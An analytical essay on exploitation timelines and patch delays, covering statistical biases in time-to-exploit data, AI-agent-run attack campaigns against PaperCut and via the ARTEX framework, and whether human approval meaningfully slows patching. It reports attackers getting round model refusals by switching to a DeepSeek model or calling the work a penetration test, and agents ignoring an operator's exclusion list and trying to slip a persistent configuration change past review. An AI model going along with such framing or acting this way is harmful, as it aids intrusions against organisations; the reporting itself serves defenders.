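Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* puts Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit at 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that it then fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and −7 days for 2025.

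The mean time from patch to attack can be negative only if the sample includes zero-days, so it is sensitive to the mix of flaws. Among the flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied, 58% were zero-days. In Mandiant's data, the share was 62% for 2021–22 and 70% for 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch on average and other flaws 120 days after it. Even if those averages stay the same, the mean falls from 27 days with 62% zero-days to 15 days with 70% and −7.5 days with 85%.

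Help Net Security suggests that the share of zero-days may be growing because attackers succeed more often with them or because defenders have become better at detecting them. If better detection is the reason, it also explains part of the fall in the mean.

Leaving out zero-days makes it easier to see whether attackers have become quicker at using news of a flaw. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first exploited 12% of their whole sample in the week after the patch. That is about 29% of the flaws that weren't zero-days. For 2023, prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a translated summary of Mandiant's study, also gives 29% within a week. The share attacked in the first week therefore shows no sign of growth, even though the overall mean time to exploitation fell from 63 days to 5 over the same years. The samples are small (about 25 and 41 flaws), however, so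 they could hide a real change.

The 5-day figure also depends on excluding outliers. According to prog.world, Mandiant left out 15 of its 138 flaws, and the mean would have been 47 days with them included. Those 15 flaws must therefore have averaged more than a year. Excluding outliers is defensible when describing a typical flaw, but a median would describe it better, and the trend is meaningful only if Mandiant treated outliers the same way every year.

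Some distortions instead make attackers look slower than they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's definition of a zero-day includes flaws that were already public but had no patch, and in those cases the attacker may have been reacting very quickly to the news. Metrick and colleagues also thought their estimates were conservative, since first attacks often go unnoticed or unreported.

Several outlets have misreported Mandiant's figures. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* applies the mean for all flaws to zero-days, which Mandiant defines as flaws attacked before the patch. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) treats the 63 days as the time between disclosure and attack. AlgeriaTech News reports that Mandiant found attackers exploit 28.3% of all CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. That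 can't be right, since attackers are known to use only a percent or two of CVEs at all. The figure appears to be a share of exploited flaws, not of all CVEs.

### How a median can fall by itself

The Zero Day Clock shows the sharpest fall. In its version of 11 May 2026, the median time to exploitation is 771 days for flaws with 2018 CVE numbers, 68 days for both 2021 and 2022, 5.3 days for 2023, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. Mayoral-Vilches used a slightly later version to argue that the time available for patching had collapsed.

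Grouping flaws by the year of their CVE number creates a bias, because attackers have had eight years to use flaws from 2018 but little more than one, at most, to use flaws from 2025. A 2025 flaw that attackers will first use in 2028 isn't in the data yet, so the 2025 group contains only the flaws that attackers reached quickly.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Imagine that every 1 January researchers publish 100 flaws that attackers will eventually use, and that the attackers' habits never change. They use 30 of the flaws on the day of publication, 15 after 100 days, 25 after 500 days and 30 after 1,000 days. The true median is 500 days in every year. An analyst who counts the known attacks at the end of 2025 would find this:

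| Year of publication | Attacked so far | Median time-to-exploit | Share attacked on day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 500 days | 30% |
| 2023 | 100 | 500 days | 30% |
| 2024 | 70 | 100 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 45 | 0 days | 67% |

The median falls to zero and the share of same-day attacks more than doubles, although the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. If the analyst instead grouped flaws by the year of the first attack, 2025 would contain 100 flaws of all ages and the median would be the correct 500 days.

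The Clock draws partly on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, but it groups them by CVE year, whereas VulnCheck groups them by when evidence of exploitation first appeared. This difference explains much of the gap between the 2025 figures of zero and 120 days.

### Jericho's critique and the Clock's method

The oldest years have the opposite bias. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* pointed out in March 2026 that almost nobody was systematically recording exploited flaws in 2018. (Jericho, who wrote it, works on VulnDB, Flashpoint's commercial database, so he is criticising a free rival, though he likes the idea of the project.) CISA began its list only in November 2021, so a flaw published in mid-2018 and listed from the start would show an interval of more than 1,200 days, even if the first attack had come within a week. Flaws that attackers used briefly in 2018 and then abandoned may never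 have been listed anywhere.

Jericho had three other main complaints:

- The site gave two definitions of time-to-exploit. One ended with confirmed exploitation and the other with an exploit becoming available, which may happen without any attack.
- The date on which a CVE entry appears is often not the date of disclosure. One entry from 1999 covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. If the entry is late, an attack that followed disclosure can look like a zero-day.
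- The Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024, but VulnDB had 89.

He concluded that the chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else", but admitted that he could hardly prove this without the raw data.

The Clock's published method addresses some of this. The organisers include only flaws that CISA or VulnCheck lists as exploited, and every source is free, so anyone can repeat the calculation. For flaws from before 2022, they look for earlier dates in VulnCheck's database of exploits, which should shorten the old intervals and make the reported trend weaker. They also discard any attack dated more than 180 days before publication, since such dates usually come from late paperwork. An audit in May 2026 confirmed that the published numbers follow from the method.

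But the audit didn't test whether the method measures the right thing. The interval still starts from publication in the US vulnerability database, and for CISA's entries it ends on the listing date. Recalculating can't recover quick attacks from 2018 that nobody recorded. The organisers also count any flaw exploited on its publication day as a zero-day. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, VulnCheck's report on 2025, warns that such flaws aren't always zero-days. This counting rule may account for part of the gap between 320 and 89.

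The method has also changed, so any figure from the site needs a date. A February 2026 version used the dates when people posted demonstration code on GitHub and set negative intervals to zero. The current version excludes demonstration code. The mean interval for 2026 was 2.4 days in the May version, based on 44 flaws. Mayoral-Vilches notes that by 1 July it was about three hours, based on roughly 73 flaws.

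He also checked the trend against the EU's vulnerability database, where the median time from publication to listing fell from 202 days for 2021 flaws to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. This adds little independent support, because by his count 99.8% of the EU's entries also appear on CISA's list. He therefore treats the result as the same data under a different dating rule.

The fall from 68 days in 2022 to 5.3 in 2023 is the most credible part of the trend. Both groups date from after CISA's list began, and both had at least two years for slow attacks to show up. Neither bias easily explains so large a fall, so attackers probably did get faster, unless the kinds of flaw on the lists changed.

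The forecasts deserve less trust. The Clock's organisers fit an exponential curve to the yearly medians. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the curve fits closely (R² = 0.98) and reaches one day in 2028, but the recorded median was already below one day for 2024 flaws. A least-squares fit to medians like these depends mostly on the largest values, which come from 2018 to 2020, when the records were worst.

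### VulnCheck's steadier picture

VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of first evidence of exploitation, which avoids the bias in the worked example, and its figures show much less acceleration. Garrity counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day their CVEs were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell back to 23.43% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's mid-year report.

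The median moved the other way, from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck's breakdown by age suggests that it fell mainly because fewer old flaws joined the list, not because the fastest attacks became more common. Flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of those added to the list in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 38% of the flaws added in 2025 within 31 days of publication, and about 39% of those added in the first half of 2026.

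Another fair way to compare years is to count the flaws attacked within a fixed time after publication. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, apparently also for half-years. The 2026 count will rise a little as late evidence comes in, but so far it shows no surge.

### Most flaws never come under attack

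All these series describe flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority of published flaws. VulnCheck puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while that of newly exploited ones grew by only 10%.

This ratio only approximates the chance that a given flaw will ever be attacked, because the newly exploited flaws include old ones and attackers may still exploit some of the new ones later. The lists are also incomplete. In March 2026, Jericho's VulnDB had 6,810 exploited flaws, compared with 4,621 on VulnCheck's list and 1,536 on CISA's. If the true number were 50% higher than VulnCheck's, the ratio would still be only about 2%.

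Even fewer flaws are attacked quickly. VulnCheck's figures imply roughly 35,000 newly published flaws in the first half of 2026, of which attackers used about 200 within a month, or one in 180. The premise that attackers adapt in hours is therefore false for most flaws that defenders have to fix, though it is true for some. The 200 flaws average more than one a day, but no single organisation runs all the affected software. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in that period were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

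A defender who could pick out the dangerous flaws in advance could rush fixes for those and take more time over the rest. Publicity is a poor guide. According to Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's study, 58% of the 2023 flaws that received media coverage had no known exploitation, nor did 72% of the flaws with a public exploit or demonstration. How hard a flaw is to exploit seems to matter more. Attackers began using a simple flaw in a WordPress payments plugin the day after an exploit came out, but took almost three months to use a harder one in Fortinet's software, though both had the same near-maximum severity score.

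Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) relays a finding by the Five Eyes governments that attackers have the most success with a flaw during the two years after its disclosure, so a patch installed after the first attack can still prevent later ones.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Most of the recorded fall happened before AI agents could have caused it. The Clock's median had dropped from 771 days to 5.3 by the 2023 group, and Mandiant's mean from 63 days to 5. Mayoral-Vilches accepts this, and argues that defenders were already losing and that agents will remove whatever time defenders had left.

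Very fast attacks are older than that too. Metrick and colleagues identified two flaws from 2018 that attackers had exploited within hours of the patch. In 2022, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, released a rule to detect attacks on a flaw in F5's network equipment. Within ten hours, the rule had triggered 2,552 times on scans and attempted break-ins.

Greater use of zero-days explains some of the early change. Sadowski and Charrier (2023), in *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*, counted 81 in 2021 and 55 in 2022, and even the lower number was almost double the total for 2020. The count has since risen and fallen. Mitchell (2025), in *Zero-day hackers shift focus to enterprise tech in Google's report*, gives Google's figures as 63 for 2022, 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. The two sources give different totals for 2022. Such counts depend on who is counting and also on when, since investigators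 keep discovering past attacks.

The companies closest to the data are cautious about AI's role in 2025's attacks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures. Rapid7 calls AI an accelerant, but its examples are mostly better phishing, faster reconnaissance and help with writing malware. Rapid7 doesn't separate AI's effect on time-to-exploit from the effects of other changes between 2024 and 2025.

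VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. It concluded that the danger was real but overhyped relative to the evidence. That evidence ends in June 2026, and many of the flaws were only months old, so it can't rule out a later rise.

These datasets record only the first known attack on each flaw, so they could also miss an important effect of AI. Suppose a skilled group exploits a flaw on day 3, and AI then lets a thousand less skilled criminals copy the attack by day 5 instead of day 60. The time-to-exploit is three days either way, but an ordinary company that patches on day 20 would usually have been safe before and now probably isn't. Measuring that change would require records of when attacks reach typical defenders, which none of these datasets contains.

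## What have attacks run by AI agents shown about speed?

Datasets of first attacks leave out how long an exploit took to build and when the attack reached ordinary organisations, but investigators can sometimes learn these things by watching a single attacker. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoy machines, did this in late August 2026. It traced how an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to build an attack on PaperCut, which schools and offices use to manage printing, and then to break into hundreds of organisations.

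### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise published a log of the campaign, with times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory and patches |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory |
| 15:55 | Agents develop exploits and test them |
| 16:05 | The system asks the operator for permission to continue |
| 18:40 | First real victim, in Australia |
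| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| 17:01 | A web firewall defeats the attack on one target |
| 17:15 | The agents find and fix a bug in their own attack |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers compromised |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers |

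The attacker went from an empty workspace to a real victim in three hours and 55 minutes. This was adaptation, since the attacker started with news of a flaw and ended with a working exploit. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model carry out programming tasks. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that GreyNoise's researchers considered the overwhelming majority of the tasks autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". The attacker also searched for other people's published exploits, so the agents may have had existing work to build on.

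Defenders had longer than four hours, because the attacker didn't begin until four days after the advisory. An organisation that installed the patch within three days was safe from this campaign, even if people approved every step. The attacker compromised almost half of the 440 servers on 2 September, so patching on 1 September would still have protected those. But the method didn't require the attacker to wait, and if the attack had begun on the day of the advisory, the first victims would have had only hours to patch.

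SC Media reports that other attackers were already exploiting the flaws before PaperCut released its patches. A dataset of first attacks would therefore show a time-to-exploit of zero or less and leave this campaign out, even though it reached 395 named organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise thinks the attacker took whatever was vulnerable. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, probably because many schools and universities buy PaperCut.

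The much-quoted 26 seconds was a burst of activity that the agents did not sustain. They broke into 78 organisations in the first hour, but would have broken into about 1,500 if they had kept up that pace.

Only 12 victims lost full control of their networks. GreyNoise found that the attacker hadn't followed up on all of the other 428 servers, so the low number doesn't show that the networks behind them were well defended. It also attributes delays of several days to the attacker's inaction. Where the agents gained full control, they took between five and 144 minutes. The web firewall is clearer evidence that a defence worked, though GreyNoise describes only one such case.

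The agents also disobeyed the attacker, who had given them a list of 28 countries to avoid. Twenty of the compromised servers were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil, and GreyNoise doesn't know why. The pause for permission delayed the attack very little, since the next logged step came less than five minutes later.

CyberInsider reports that Google's investigations found a similar pace, with one criminal using a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. A year earlier, Anthropic described an extortionist who used its Claude Code agent against at least 17 organisations in a month. The PaperCut campaign reached far more organisations in two days, but the attacker did much less inside most of them.

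### Spreading versus adapting

A few days before GreyNoise's report, Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, dismissed "machine speed" as marketing. The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute, more than the PaperCut agents managed in their first hour. Hutchins adds that a language model is one of the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

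He is right about how fast a finished attack can spread, but the case against human approval depends on how fast attackers turn new information into a new attack. Worms were slow by that measure. Slammer appeared six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry appeared two months after the patch for its flaw. A defender with a 20-day update cycle, including approval, would have been safe from both. Worms are a reason to install patches before an attack starts, but they don't show that patches must be installed within hours of release.

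GreyNoise's four-hour figure measures adaptation, which Hutchins's example of worms doesn't cover, so it counts against his argument on that point. Such speed has precedent, since Metrick and colleagues found two flaws from 2018 that attackers had exploited within hours of the patch. The amount of other work one attacker got done does seem new. By the next morning the agents had built the exploit, tested it on a practice network, listed about a thousand possible targets and started attacking them. Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have taken without AI. The attacker was probably not a beginner, because GreyNoise had seen attacks from the same address on other companies' products since early July.

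The evidence is mixed on how well attackers who use AI adapt when something goes wrong. In February 2026, Moses, Amazon's security chief, described an attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this attacker struggled whenever a plan met resistance and had trouble writing new exploits or working out why an attempt had failed. In September, the PaperCut agents repaired their own attack mid-campaign, so not all attackers who use AI share the first attacker's weakness. The two had different skills and tools, however, so progress in AI can't explain all of the difference.

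A case from May falls somewhere in between. Unit 42 recovered the log of an agent that had mistakenly exposed its operator's entire workspace to the internet. After failing against its first targets, the agent surveyed ten families of software for a more promising flaw, chose one and tried again, apparently without further instructions. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. It adapted far faster than its operator could have, but it achieved less. All of its attacks failed, whereas the operator, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close, because its attacks would have worked on targets with weaker settings.

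### Attacks that came before the fix

An incident in August 2026 suggests that attackers can start before a fix is available to install. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) relays the account of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Developers had shared a security fix for discussion. He says this stage normally takes a few days, and a release within a week or two is reasonable. But within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. He then learned that his own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, using a DeepSeek model after Claude Fable refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) repeats his conclusion that a rumour now seems to give attackers enough information to work from.

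Of these findings, only Madhavapeddy's own test shows AI at work. The probes show that somebody was automatically monitoring public code, but an ordinary script can do that, and there is no report that they succeeded. In the test, an agent did get from a hint to a flaw, but this was a single test by an expert who knew there was something to find. An attacker who follows rumours will also chase false ones, though wasted searches may not matter much if the attacker's agents are cheap to run.

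If the finding holds more widely, public review puts open-source projects at risk largely regardless of how long approval takes. Their volunteers often review a proposed fix in public before users can install it, so even a review that lasts an afternoon would give attackers a head start. Reviewing the fix in private would remove most of that head start while still having a person check it.

Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer, roughly three quarters of which contained something worth looking at. The wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he was releasing fixes without one. These delays will worsen the problem Jericho described, where a late CVE entry makes an ordinary attack look like a zero-day.

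PHP2Shell looks more alarming, but there is less evidence that AI was involved in the attack. The name refers to flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Moses reports that one of Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October 2026, four days before they were disclosed. The defenders did use AI to find the first flaw. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, researchers at the security firm Wiz found it with several AI models on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October.

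The attacker may have heard about the flaws from one of the people keeping them secret, or may have found them independently, with or without AI. The 58 days between report and patch were long enough for either. The attempt came through an anonymising network, which hides who made it. The PHP2Shell record is therefore evidence only of early exploitation. It is also little help in judging human approval at the organisations that run PHP, because on 17 October they had no patch to approve.

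Attackers were targeting flaws before or within hours of disclosure without any known help from AI. According to AWS, the Interlock ransomware group used a flaw in Cisco's firewall software 36 days before the flaw was disclosed in March 2026. Groups linked to China attacked the React2Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, published in May 2026, describes the clearest case involving AI, the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

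### How many criminals use agents?

In his September essay, Hutchins called attacks automated by AI "extremely rare" and promised to be the first to raise the alarm if that changed. He had studied criminals' systems from the inside for more than a decade. In his experience, most criminals look for whatever is cheap and good enough, and they can rent almost any tool they need from other criminals. He also cited a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute set Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against a deliberately vulnerable practice network with no defenders. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins put the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

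GreyNoise's report doesn't refute this by itself, because a single campaign can't show how common such campaigns are. It does show that at least some criminals had gone beyond the "half-hearted" attempts to use AI that Hutchins had been seeing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) supports his view of September, reporting that early-adopting attackers were only then beginning to move from prompting chatbots to using agents.

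That changed within weeks, largely because of ARTEX, a free framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents pursue it with little further help. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copied it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) links it to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and to a compromise of ConnectWise's backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems.

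Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Amazon has more direct evidence of AI at work. Between 3 October and 5 November, its decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes one of these campaigns, in which the agents stole access keys to AI models and used them to get the computing they needed to steal more.

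The growth in known victims is also hard to dismiss. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for Wiz, reports that companies disclosed twenty further incidents in about three weeks, after nine in Wiz's previous count. Wiz was tracking a dozen opportunistic campaigns, and the activity attributed to ARTEX comes from many unrelated operators. By mid-November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had concluded that agent-run attacks had crossed a significant threshold. Wiz and Google sell security products, and their security teams work together, so their reports aren't fully independent. But the FBI, which has no products to sell, describes the same trend.

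Costs also look different now. The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap and show no reluctance when the user calls the work a penetration test. Hutchins's price was for one of the most capable models of its time working on a hard exercise, so it is little guide to the cost of using a cheap model against thousands of easy targets.

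Hutchins's claim that agent-run attacks were rare was therefore reasonable in September but out of date by November. He may still be right that most criminals don't use agents, because these counts leave out criminals who don't use AI. The logs of attackers' prompts that Cisco Talos collected also cover only people who use AI. They show attackers using it to write malware, expand their operations and look for flaws.

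His other expectation, that AI would bring faster versions of familiar attacks, has held up well, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view of the autumn's attacks. McCarthy and Ramati found the agents easy to notice because they try every way in at once and many label their own activity "pentest". GreyNoise agrees with Hutchins that hardening systems still works, and this advice applies regardless of how many criminals use AI.

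### Time inside the network

The most quoted speeds measure how quickly attackers move after a break-in. CrowdStrike's average breakout time, the time an attacker takes to get from the first machine to others, is 29 minutes, but the fastest case took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI drove the later part of the fall. That seems right, though AI could still be sustaining a trend that began without it.

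Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is the time between first access and the hand-off to another criminal group. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* attributes this speed to a change in how access is sold. The groups that sell it used to break in and then look for a buyer. Now they install the buyer's software as part of the break-in, which makes the hand-off almost immediate without AI or faster thinking.

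Published times for agents are short but not clearly shorter than the best human times. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. This can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because the FBI starts counting before the break-in. The PaperCut agents' fastest time from break-in to full control was five minutes, but GreyNoise recorded them gaining full control only 12 times in that campaign.

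Amazon published another case in December. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, describes an AI agent attacking a decoy server, almost unaided, in under 13 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that the agent took 94 actions without a syntax error and picked out the most valuable target available in 348 milliseconds. Amazon had designed the decoy to be inviting, so the case shows how fast an agent can work when nothing resists it.

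These times all belong to the response clock. For response, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) recommends that systems contain attacks automatically by cutting off stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and that staff review the activity afterwards.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which AI agents did work that would normally take human operators about two weeks. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) puts the actual time at under ten hours. The agents also tried to gain lasting access by slipping a change into the company's system configuration. According to the security vendor Fidelis Security, this failed because the company required a second person to review the change before it took effect.

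## Where does the defender's time go, and how much of it is human approval?

The PaperCut attacker went from an advisory to a first victim in less than four hours, but organisations usually take weeks to install a fix. The telecoms company Verizon tracks this delay in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, and the median number of listed flaws they had to repair rose from 11 to 16.

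AI probably had little to do with this decline. The data end in the autumn of 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that they predate the rapid growth in AI-assisted research into flaws. Verizon attributes the decline to the number of flaws, which AI has since increased.

### Nine days or 43?

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records, but its own analysis of them seems to contradict the 43 days. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports a median of nine days from detecting a listed flaw to closing it, the same as the year before.

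Qualys measures the repair time for each flaw on each machine, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on all its affected machines. If a company patches 99 of its 100 affected machines on day nine and the last one on day 43, the median repair time is nine days by Qualys's method, but the repair time is 43 days by Verizon's. Both medians also seem to leave out unfinished repairs. Verizon's must, because only 26% of flaws were fully repaired, and a median for all flaws can't be calculated until at least half of them are.

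Qualys also found that 35% of affected machines were still vulnerable four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, remained open after a year. That share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points in the preceding 12 weeks, so hardly anyone was still working on them. Qualys attributes these cases to critical systems, unclear ownership, old technology, restrictions on when changes can happen and a lack of automated installation. It doesn't list waiting for approval, though restrictions on the timing of changes come close. The omission is notable because Qualys sells automated repair and blames human delay elsewhere in the same report.

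In an earlier edition of the report, laptops and other user devices had median repair times of under 14 days. For four flaws in servers and network equipment, Qualys found medians of 116 to 232 days, which it attributed to downtime, maintenance windows and manual updates. Restarting a main router can disconnect a whole office, whereas restarting a laptop interrupts one person for a few minutes. Managers may also take longer to approve changes to servers, but this seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of several months.

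### The steps of an update

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for a breakdown by step. It draws on records shared by an Australian state health agency and the American company that patched its 1,500 servers, covering 2016 to 2021, and on observation of 66 of their meetings. The agency had set a time limit for each phase, and 132 of the 232 completed tasks overran. The table combines those limits with other evidence about each step.

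| Step | Agency's limit | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | 2 days after the patch's release | None |
| Receive a fix | None | 9 days from disclosure on average for Mandiant's 2018–19 flaws; 58 days from private report for PHP2Shell |
| Find affected machines | End of week 1 | Roughly 4 days after CISA's listing, from Qualys' medians |
| Test | End of week 2 | Late tasks overran by 3.6 months on average |
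| Approve | No separate limit | At least 42 days in one case at the agency |
| Schedule downtime | No separate limit | An 18-day ban on changes in one case at the agency |
| Install | End of week 4 | 7 months for one task involving rural servers |
| Verify | Next monthly cycle | Several weeks of monitoring after some fixes |

The four days for finding machines are only a rough estimate. They are the difference between two Qualys medians: 13 days from CISA's listing to repair, and nine days from detection to repair. That difference may not match the typical delay between listing and detection.

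At the agency, 54% of the late tasks were delayed at installation, 15% at testing and 15% at verification. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded why tasks were late, usually finding several reasons for each. Poor coordination was the most common, at 24.9% of the 417 reasons recorded, followed by late delivery of information that somebody else needed, at 16.8%.

Time spent waiting for approval counts as coordination, along with delays from lost emails, slow vendors and confusion over responsibilities. Approvals had to pass through several teams, and the hospitals had to agree to each interruption. In May 2019, for example, the team asked to move one server's patching to a quieter time of day because backups were slowing it down, and five weeks later the business side still hadn't replied.

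These percentages could understate how many late tasks poor coordination affected. A quarter of the 417 reasons is about 104, so if the researchers counted each reason once per task, poor coordination affected almost four fifths of the late tasks. Waiting for approval accounted for an unknown share of those coordination problems. The study also can't show how many days approval took, because it counts the reasons for each delay without dividing the delay's length among them.

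One published entry does give some dates. In June 2018, someone raised the need to replace an outdated web browser on the agency's older servers. A price quote was awaiting approval on 7 September, and on 19 October the team still had to confirm that it had been granted. The task closed the following May, after 328 days. The known wait for approval was 42 days, or 13% of the total, though the true wait may have been longer. The approval was for spending money, so a security team couldn't have waived it by trusting its software more.

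Hospital approvals raise a similar difficulty. When a hospital approves a restart, it is deciding when its staff can do without the system. A machine could give the same answer in a second, but the staff would still need the system until the agreed time. Counting the whole wait as human approval would therefore exaggerate how much time autonomy could save.

### What instant approval would save

Nobody has published a breakdown of Verizon's 43 days, so this one is illustrative. Suppose that after detecting a flaw, a company spends five days finding and ranking the affected machines, seven testing the patch, three getting approval, 14 waiting for a maintenance window, 12 installing the patch everywhere and two verifying it. Instant approval would cut the 43 days to 40, a saving of 7%. If approval took ten of the 43 days, the saving would be 23%. Approval would have to take more than three weeks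 for instant approval to halve the total.

The three days saved are an average, and most patches may gain nothing. If the company restarts its servers once a month, a patch that is ready three days sooner will usually wait for the same restart. About one in ten will catch an earlier restart and arrive a month sooner. More frequent restarts would help nearly all patches.

Qualys reports that attackers first exploited a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after disclosure, and that organisations took 242 days on average to repair it. With instant approval, the average repair would have come before the first attack only if waiting for approval had taken up more than 171 of those 242 days.

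WebLogic was one of 52 prominent flaws for which Qualys compared the two times. The average organisation was slower than the first attacker in 88% of cases, or about 46 flaws. Attackers had used 26 of the 52 before disclosure, and the average organisation was slower on about 20 of the other 26. That is still a poor record, although time-to-exploit measures the first attack anywhere in the world, and Qualys acknowledges that its sample may lean towards high-profile flaws.

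### Why the queue matters more than the signature

Qualys' figures also suggest that defenders fell behind because their workload grew rather than because they worked more slowly. The number of cases in its records rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi (2026) gives the same explanation in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys.

A queue can become much longer well before work exceeds capacity. When flaws arrive at random and need varying amounts of work, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

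*average time to repair = 1 ÷ (repairs the team can complete per month − flaws arriving per month)*

If a team can complete 20 repairs a month and 15 flaws arrive each month, the average flaw takes a fifth of a month, or six days, from arrival to repair. If 19 arrive, it takes a month. The extra time is all spent waiting, because the staff work as fast as before.

If a manager outside the team also takes two days to approve each fix, the total becomes eight days when the team has time to spare and 32 days when it is busy. Approval causes a quarter of the delay in the first case and a sixteenth in the second. If more than 20 flaws arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing no matter how quickly the manager approves fixes, as in SDA Bocconi's example.

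Approval matters more if it takes up the repair team's working time. Suppose 19 flaws arrive each month, and dropping approval would let the engineers complete 21 repairs a month instead of 20. The average time to repair would halve, from 30 days to 15. This is the strongest argument for removing approval from an overloaded team, but any other way to complete one extra repair a month would have the same effect.

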